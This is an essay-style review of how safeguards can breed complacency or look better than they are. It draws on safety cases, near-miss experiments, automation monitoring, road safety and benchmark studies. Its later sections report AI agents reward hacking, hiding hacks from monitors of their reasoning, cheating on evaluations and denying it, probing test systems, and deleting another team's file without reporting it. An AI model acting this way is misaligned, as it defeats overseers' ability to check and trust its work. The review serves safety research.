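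Self-testing is the most familiar problem. In its report on the oil spill, the commission praised the FAA for using Boeing's own engineers to approve technical data. It called this a good example of government and industry sharing experts. The first crash of a 737 MAX came seven years later. AI companies likewise hold most of the expertise in their field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors access to companies' confidential information, with levels of assurance from a limited review to continuous verification. Auditors would still need to be independent of the companies in practice, which QinetiQ was not when it advised on the Nimrod.

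Peer inspection would solve part of the expertise problem. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step toward an INPO for AI by testing each other's models and publishing the results. But the AI industry mostly lacks the conditions that made INPO work. Utilities seldom competed for the same customers, they ran similar reactors, and they shared an insurer, whereas AI companies compete directly and guard their methods. The commission saw similar obstacles in the oil industry, where companies worried about trade secrets and antitrust law. It also warned against self-policing without a strong regulator. In 2004 US financial regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which the regulators ended as a failure during the 2008 financial crisis.

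Safety cases are more developed. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent used inside a company won't leak the company's data. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds versions of the model that try to leak data in a test environment. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the tests. A record of what the red team did would meet the Navy's standard of evidence. The claim about real use would be much harder to support to that standard, because nobody can verify it in advance.

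Even in older industries, it isn't clear how well safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence of their benefits, and they discuss critics, including Leveson, who think safety cases may do harm, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft may have. A safety case would be harder to reduce to paperwork if it had to list the evidence against it and a reviewer were free to reject it.

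ALARP would be useful for AI because it requires a developer to keep reducing a risk even after someone has accepted it. The rule against reverse ALARP would apply to a company that wanted to drop a monitor because it slows the product and rarely catches anything. In Britain, though, inspectors usually judge what is reasonably practicable by established good practice, and Barkett and colleagues point out that in a new technology whatever the industry does becomes the standard. If all the leading developers dropped the same monitor, it might no longer count as good practice, and ALARP would then permit its removal.

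All three industries also depended on someone who could stop operations and afford to do so. The Navy can keep a submarine in port and has no commercial rivals. AI companies do have rivals, so a regulator's power to stop them all matters more. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, much faster than airlines can ground a fleet. Once the company has published the model's weights for anyone to download, neither the company nor a regulator can recall every copy.

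## Experiments on near misses, partial protection and vigilance

Psychologists have tested several steps in the argument about complacency by giving two groups of people the same facts, except for one detail, and comparing their decisions. This can isolate the effect of a near miss or a new safeguard, which histories of real organizations can't do. The experiments usually involve one person at a time and last minutes or hours.

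### Near misses

People can judge a near miss much as they judge a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both more favorably than the one whose mission failed. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

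Some of this could be sensible. Suppose an engineer thinks a procedure carries either a 1% or a 20% risk of disaster, and considers the two equally likely. Her average estimate is 10.5%. One uneventful run should lower it to about 9.5%, and seven in a row should bring it below 5%. But if she knew the true risk from the start, a lucky run shouldn't change her estimate. And if she discovered during the run that a part had broken, her estimate should probably go up.

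Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were updating their estimates like this, and concluded that they mostly were not. Near-miss information made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimates of the probability of failure. Staff could therefore grow more comfortable with an AI agent while their company kept reporting the same failure rate for it, and a questionnaire only about probabilities wouldn't reveal the change.

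Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar result for hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. People with near-miss information were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, on whether to evacuate, they varied the statistical probability of damage, and near-miss information still had a strong effect.

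Near misses can also make people more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". If a house survives a mudslide because of where the trees happened to stand, the near miss could be either kind, depending on whether the owner focuses on the house's survival or on the lucky position of the trees.

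This suggests that AI developers could take an easy precaution by stating in incident reports what harm nearly occurred. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction to send money to a stranger, and the payment fails only because the stranger's account is closed. A report could accurately say only that no money was lost, but the experiments give a reason to add that the company would have lost $40,000 if the account had been open.

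Dillon and Tinsley worked on all of these near-miss studies, so evidence from other researchers is important. Much of that evidence concerns outcome bias, the closely related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a 1988 experiment that had only 20 participants. They asked 692 people to judge a decision to perform a heart operation. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed.

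The average rating was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. The average person who read about a success therefore rated the decision more favorably than about 80% of those who read about a failure. Even among people who said that the outcome shouldn't count, the average rating was 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

Professionals with a lot at stake behave similarly. NBA coaches change their starting lineup more often after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even though the two results reveal almost the same thing about a team. The entry *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* in FORRT's database of replications records that a second group of researchers confirmed this in 2023. However, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm a related finding, that chance outcomes affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was.

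Studies of real storms have found weaker effects than experiments with hypothetical ones. Dillon describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter in South Carolina, which Hurricane Bertha missed in 1996. They found that the false alarm played only a minor part when people who had evacuated for Bertha decided whether to leave again for Hurricane Fran later that year. Florida households threatened by Hurricane Dorian in 2019 reported less worry after it missed them, though this isn't necessarily complacency, since anyone would worry less once the storm had gone. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared survey respondents with actual evacuees and found that hypothetical hurricanes provoked stronger reactions than real ones, so experiments based on short written scenarios may exaggerate how much people respond.

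### Watching a machine that mostly works

People can learn from a near miss only if somebody notices it. In many systems, that job falls to a person who is supervising a machine while doing other work.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator over four half-hour sessions. Each person kept a moving target centered and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The person had to step in whenever the computer missed one. For some people the computer's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for the rest it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at catching the computer's failures than people in the variable-reliability group.

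*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure in more detail for a group of 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The computer caught 14 of them at its more reliable setting and nine at its less reliable one, leaving two or seven for the person. People whose computer kept switching between settings were soon catching more than 80% of what it missed, while the others' detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The people whose computer had stayed at one setting improved, but they never caught up with the other group.

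The experimenters had told all of these people that the computer was imperfect and had asked them to supervise it. Knowing that the safeguard would sometimes fail was not enough to keep them alert.

However, the experimenters had also told them to focus on the other two tasks, and it makes sense to give less attention to a job that a machine is mostly doing. If that fully explained the result, people with the worse computer should have watched it more closely, since it left them more than three times as many malfunctions to catch. They did not do noticeably better, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because with 24 people divided among four arrangements, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

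Competing tasks clearly made monitoring worse. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability changed. This kind of complacency therefore depends partly on how managers design the job. A reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions between meetings is more likely to miss problems than one who has nothing else to do.

A computer that misses one malfunction in eight is far less reliable than most real safeguards. Later experiments used more realistic reliability, with a single automation failure for operators to detect over three sessions. The higher reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and their performance declined as they gained experience with the system.

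A better but still imperfect filter can reduce the number of attacks that get through, even if it makes reviewers complacent. If a filter catches 90% of attacks and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the rest, 2% get through. If a better filter catches 99% and a complacent reviewer catches only 30% of the rest, 0.7% get through. But if someone finds a kind of attack that the filter can't recognize at all, the alert reviewer would miss 20% of those attacks and the complacent one 70%.

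People stayed alert when reliability varied, so one remedy is to show reviewers failures more often. Airport security screeners sometimes see fake images of weapons among the real luggage. An AI developer could similarly plant harmful actions among those a reviewer has to approve, and use the results to estimate how many real ones the reviewer would miss.

### Checking the output of current AI systems

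A language model's mistakes are harder to spot than an out-of-range needle in the flight simulator. A wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, and the user may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US and found that most knew AI systems make mistakes. Many respondents also said that they check what AI tells them, for example against other online sources. But people tend to overstate good habits in surveys, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies in which few people inspected the evidence behind an AI answer while working on a task, even when the system linked to it.

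The strongest evidence that people miss these mistakes comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and score the results. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), which about 70% did. One group could see only correct suggestions, while the other received some with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course had not fully protected them.

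The comparison doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did on its own. Good advice may have raised the first group's scores, which would explain part of the gap. A third group with no AI would separate the two effects.

Experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions in one experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

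The radiologists saw far more errors than a useful product would make, and the suggestions did not come from a real AI. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a suggestion can sway an expert, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

Warnings are the easiest response to implement, and many chatbots display one permanently. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each designed to fit two possible diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. They then read advice arguing for the other diagnosis and were told it came from ChatGPT. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

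The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. The cases were ambiguous, so the advice was never simply wrong and the trial couldn't test whether a warning helps people catch errors. The students already gave the advice about half the weight that people usually give an adviser in such experiments, which left little room for the warning to make them more cautious. The estimate of the warning's effect was also imprecise, with a confidence interval that ran from cutting the odds of changing an answer by more than half to multiplying them by about two and a half.

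Still, few people expect much from these labels. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a June 2026 research review that reached a similar conclusion about AI advisers run by organizations. A warning that protects the company from blame without changing what users do would be mitigation theater, but the students' trial is too limited to prove that this is true of the usual warning.

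A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which to check. Suppose one answer in 50 is wrong and a check takes five minutes. A user who checks everything will spend more than four hours on each error found. If the system improves until one answer in 500 is wrong, that rises to about 42 hours, and it is understandable if people stop checking. Now suppose the system can mark a tenth of its answers as doubtful, and these contain 80% of the errors. At the original error rate, a user who checks only the marked answers will find an error about every half hour.

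The experiments fit this reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites several studies in which telling people how uncertain a model was made them think more carefully, recognize unreliable advice or rely on it less. Some studies found that links and explanations helped too.

Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why this had not fully succeeded. They concluded that it could still work if automated methods for discovering a model's failures improve.

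Work habits may matter as well. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted misinformation in chatbot answers, imitating invented facts, outdated information and the effects of prompt injection. It then measured how much of the misinformation reached people's finished work. People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified an answer. People who adopted more of the errors kept returning to the chatbot's text. But careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to avoid errors, so telling everyone to read the instructions first might not help much.

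### Brakes and seat belts

Someone who trusts a safeguard too much may stop checking it, and may also rely on its protection to do something more dangerous. This second response is called risk compensation. The best-known tests of it come from road safety, and their results conflict.

In the 1980s, a taxi company in Munich fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and their colleagues followed the fleet for three years, during which it had 747 accidents. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than the others. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

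Together, the accident figures and the observers' ratings suggest that the drivers offset the extra safety by driving harder. Without the ratings, the accident figures could also mean that the brakes were useless. Taxi drivers are unusually likely to respond this way because they earn more by finishing trips quickly and drive enough to learn exactly what their brakes can do.

Studies of seat belt laws have mostly found little or no compensation. When Newfoundland made belts compulsory in 1982, Lund and Zador compared its drivers with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. They measured speed, following distance and behavior at junctions, and found no sign that the newly belted drivers were taking more risks. In a 2003 study of US states, Cohen and Einav found that greater belt use reduced overall traffic deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant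 evidence that belts encouraged careless driving.

A small go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller helps explain why results might differ. People drove around a track with or without a belt, and then some switched to the other condition. Separate groups of belted and unbelted drivers went at about the same speed. But people who started without a belt and then put one on sped up more than people who wore one throughout. Risk compensation may therefore depend on people noticing a change in their protection, an effect that comparing separate groups can't show.

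Better brakes also change what a driver can do with the car, while a seat belt matters only in a crash. AI safeguards include both kinds. A filter that users never see gives them little to respond to. But because a sandbox confines an agent to a limited environment, a programmer using one may stop approving each command and leave the agent running overnight. That could be a good use of a sandbox, but only if it is as secure as the programmer thinks.

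### Does a partial remedy weaken support for a stronger one?

Critics of partial AI safeguards often worry more about politics than about individual users. They fear that fewer people will support a pause or strict limits if they believe companies are managing the risk. Climate researchers have tested a similar fear about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. This would offset some warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it, and opponents worry that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions.

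Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested whether learning about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to pay for emissions reductions. They gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to pay for reductions, and those who had first learned about the technology contributed more than those who had not. The researchers attributed this to fear, since people who saw the technology as a threat had a further reason to avoid needing it. Kahan and colleagues (2015) studied 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and found that participants who read about geoengineering also became slightly more concerned about climate change than those in a control group.

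Less alarming remedies may have the opposite effect. In 2017, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues studied how Americans responded to learning about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air, such as planting forests or building machines to capture it. The information made climate change seem less threatening to some people, which reduced their support for policies to cut emissions. The effect was indirect, and carbon removal is a different technology, so this doesn't contradict the German result. But it suggests that the reaction depends on whether a remedy sounds frightening or reassuring.

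Most AI safeguards, such as content filters, monitors and safety tests, sound reassuring. In this respect they are more like planting trees than dimming the sun, so the German result is less comforting for AI companies than it might seem. But a company that admits how often its safeguards fail might alarm people instead. The comparison is also loose because people can cut some of their own emissions, but no individual can pause AI development. People who support a pause are asking a government or a few companies to act, and may doubt that they will, however dangerous AI seems.

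Hoes and Gilardi tested a related claim about AI, that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In their survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. People can evidently worry about two dangers at once, but these results don't show whether one remedy displaces another, because a safeguard is supposed to make people worry less.

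Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning some people to read about an AI system's safeguards and others to read something unrelated, then asking both groups whether they support a pause. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in support from 60% to 55%. They would also have to decide what counts as complacency, because people who hear about a safeguard that really makes AI safer have a good reason to want fewer restrictions.

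One way around this is to describe a safeguard unrelated to the danger. Participants might read about a filter that blocks offensive language, then say whether companies should pause work on systems that could escape human control. If support for a pause fell, the filter would have falsely reassured them. Another group could read about a relevant safeguard and its known failure rate, to test whether disclosing the rate prevents false reassurance.

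### From individuals to organizations

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave out most of what happens in a company. A person in a flight simulator works alone for two hours, has no boss and loses nothing by catching a failure. An engineer at an AI company may have spent months on a product and may have to ask colleagues to delay it. Organizations also keep records, employ specialists and can assign someone to investigate near misses, and these practices might cancel out the errors of individual judgment.

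Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analyzed US airline data from 1990 to 2007, which covered 64 airlines according to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*. They controlled for lasting differences between airlines, such as some being more careful in general. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not become safer after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

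The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time as the near misses. But its results match those of the experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling fairly closely. Specialists and reporting systems didn't remove the difference between a near miss that looks dangerous and one that looks like an ordinary flight.

Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives the example of Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off a short runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which would probably have worked on a longer runway. It had worked before, and each success looked like more evidence that it was safe.

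Near misses can be ambiguous even with better data. The same article describes a month of ground surveillance at four airports, during which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta and six times in Minneapolis. Atlanta had about four times as many encounters between aircraft, so its rate per encounter was slightly lower, but a low rate could reflect either skill or luck.

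Managers can influence how their staff interpret near misses. Madsen also studied the safety climate at NASA, and Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) reports that people there were more likely to recognize a near miss when they understood the significance of the project. This finding seems more useful than general advice to stay vigilant, because a manager can explain the consequences of a failure.

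Learning from near misses is harder for AI developers than for airlines. Madsen explains the airline results by arguing that companies learn from a near miss when they already know that the same kind of event has caused accidents. Airlines have that knowledge from decades of crashes. When an AI agent exceeds its permissions without doing damage, that kind of event may not have caused a disaster yet, and airlines didn't learn from near misses like that.

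## Benchmark studies: when safety measures look better than they are

AI developers have no history of disasters to learn from, so they judge their safety work largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. A safety score that rises with each new model can make the danger seem to be falling, even if the score rose for some other reason.

### Claims and safeguards

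Safety-washing means exaggerating how safe work or products are, or how much they contribute to safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had already used the word in 2018. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He also pointed out that greenwashing can do some good. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels probably saves a little water, whatever its motives.

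Safety-washing means exaggerating how much a safeguard helps, while mitigation theater means using a safeguard that does little to reduce risk. Either can happen without the other, since a company can exaggerate the benefits of a good filter or accurately describe a useless one. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, was mitigation theater even though nobody used it in advertising.

Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, lists several safety-washing tactics, such as blurring the difference between safety and other things people want from AI. A commenter objected that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This objection is fair when someone calls a rival's research agenda safety-washing, but it is less convincing when a company publishes a score, because other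 people can check what the score measures.

Checking what a safety benchmark measures matters even if everyone is honest. If a standard truthfulness test mostly measures general knowledge, a company that knows this and still advertises its score as progress on safety is misrepresenting the result, while a researcher who reports the score in good faith is not. Outsiders see the same number in both cases and would need internal documents to distinguish them. The honest mistake may be harder to correct because nobody involved thinks anything is wrong.

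### How Ren and colleagues tested the tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models with openly available weights, and had four steps:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread.
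2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. This single number, the capabilities score, captured 70.8% of the variation among the models.
3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. It compares two rankings, and is 100% if they match exactly, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

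For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college admission exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a correlation in this range is hard to distinguish from another ability test. They counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
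|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
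| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text-based games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities. Many were also highly correlated with the amount of computation used in training (83.1% for TruthfulQA), so a developer could expect a better score just from training a bigger model.

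A benchmark's name was a poor guide to its group. Among tests of resistance to attack, for example, older ones that use misleading or altered text correlated closely with ability, at up to 81.5%, but those that use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) did not.

Even the choice of formula can change how well calibrated a model appears. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 99% confidence is badly overconfident, since it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, but it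 gets a much better score of 0.098. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a formula that isolates calibration error.

Ren and colleagues also describe how BBQ, a test of social bias, was used against its creators' advice. BBQ has ambiguous questions that can reveal a stereotype and unambiguous ones that serve as a comparison. Scores on the unambiguous questions had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety metric for its Gemma models, though this could easily have been an honest mistake.

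With only 26 models, these results have wide margins of error. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −8% to 64% for Discrim-Eval, where the measured value was 33.2%, and from about 63% to 92% for ETHICS, where it was 82.2%. Even these ranges assume that the models are independent, but several are versions from the same company and so are not.

The models tested were also open models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and are far weaker than those of 2026. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, which alone could produce a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

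### When safety improves with ability

A property that improves with capability may still make a model safer. A chatbot that repeats fewer myths about vaccines is safer to ask about vaccines, even if it improved only because the model got bigger.

Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they reply that overall risk may still rise, because the growth in ability that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge useful for weapons. In their data, the models that did best on ETHICS tended to do worst on biosecurity. They also argue that safety researchers should work on the problems that won't shrink as models grow, and leave the others to other people.

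This is a good argument about who deserves credit and where to spend money, but the vaccine answers may still be safer. A company with a better TruthfulQA score can reasonably say that its model is more accurate. The score alone is not evidence that its safety team achieved anything or that the model is less dangerous in other ways.

A high correlation between safety scores and capability can even be a sign of success. As adamk and colleagues explain, the ideal is to find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If someone found a method that made stronger models harder to jailbreak, jailbreak resistance would start to correlate with capability, but that wouldn't make the benchmark useless. A high correlation is therefore a reason to examine a score more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the benchmark is useful.

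### What later studies found

The 2024 study treated Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer, as an alignment benchmark and found a 62.1% correlation between its rankings and general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) used the same leaderboard to measure general capability. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those rankings and safety, which it measured by models' inclination toward dangerous behavior when they act as agents. This fits the earlier study, where scores on tests of moral knowledge tracked capability but scores on tests of behavior didn't.

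*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows how fragile such figures can be. One safety measure's correlation with a test of general knowledge fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the number of models grew from nine to 20. The audit also found a flaw unrelated to capability in a benchmark where models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Under one common scoring formula, five models scored worse than a program that gives the same verdict on every record.

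Safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models similarly, while scores on those for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero. The paper doesn't conclude that the tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may cover several separate things.

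When benchmarks that claim to measure the same property disagree, a company has a lot of choice about which results to report. If five such benchmarks rank ten equally good models independently and at random, each model has a 41% chance of coming first on at least one of them. A company that publishes only its best result can then look like the leader without saying anything false.

Many benchmarks also test simpler situations than the ones people worry about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use a single exchange with the model, and only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey by Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some reported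 improvements may therefore be noise.

These studies show that safety scores often warrant less confidence than people might place in them, but none shows that a company became complacent because of a misleading score.

### A measure that improved as the failure went silent

A safety measure can also become misleading when developers train a model against it. Google described an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

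The failure was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checks on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. A coding agent might alter a test so that its broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning often describes such shortcuts, so developers can catch some of them by reading it. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

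Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a model that learned to mention shortcuts less. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

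A developer who counted only suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement. Google found the problem because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

This was a small run outside any production model, so the figures may not apply to larger runs. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so someone reading its reasoning could still have caught most of them. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Publishing it was the opposite of safety-washing, since the company could have kept quiet about a training error that outsiders would never have noticed.

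Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the five models in the cybersecurity tests would not admit it when asked. An alternative is to plant shortcuts whose use software can detect, as Efroni (2026) does in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. This method doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on a human judge, but it covers only the planted shortcuts.

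### Publishing failure rates

When critics say imperfect safeguards are only for show, defenders can respond by publishing how often the safeguards fail. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how models from many developers perform on 17 benchmarks. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

The benchmark described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

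OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates also varied widely among Google's models. Two of its newer ones, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

This spread makes it hard to call most of these failures unavoidable. An impossibility result may rule out a model that never cheats, but it can't explain a rate of 62.8% when another model's rate is 0.8% on the same tasks. The lowest rate achieved is a rough upper limit on the part that nobody yet knows how to remove. A developer with a much higher rate may have good reasons, such as building a smaller and cheaper model, but should defend these as choices about cost.

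Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that never cheated in 25 unrelated scenarios might still cheat in up to about 12% of other situations, by the 3/n rule. According to a headline quotation in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), cheating on such tasks points to worse problems where more is at stake. This is plausible and, if true, makes the low-stakes tasks informative, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

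How often a model cheats can also depend heavily on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A company that measures one agent at a time and then deploys hundreds together could therefore badly underestimate how much they will cheat.

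Published rates could make failure seem normal. If most agents cheat in 10% of runs, a developer may feel comfortable at 8%. But publishing the figures also lets customers move to a model that cheats in 1%.

### Telling a safeguard from theater

The most basic test of a safeguard is whether it reduces harm compared with not having it. Counts of staff trained, prompts blocked or pages written don't measure this. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran a suitable comparison for an instruction telling models not to cheat, a safeguard that could easily have been only for show. In the experiment, 22 models each attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and all 1,518 attempts were audited.

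Models cheated in 33.0% of attempts without an instruction against cheating, and in 8.5% with the strictest version, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But the instruction increased cheating in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the testing system. If the audit had checked only for web searches, the instruction would have looked more effective than it was.

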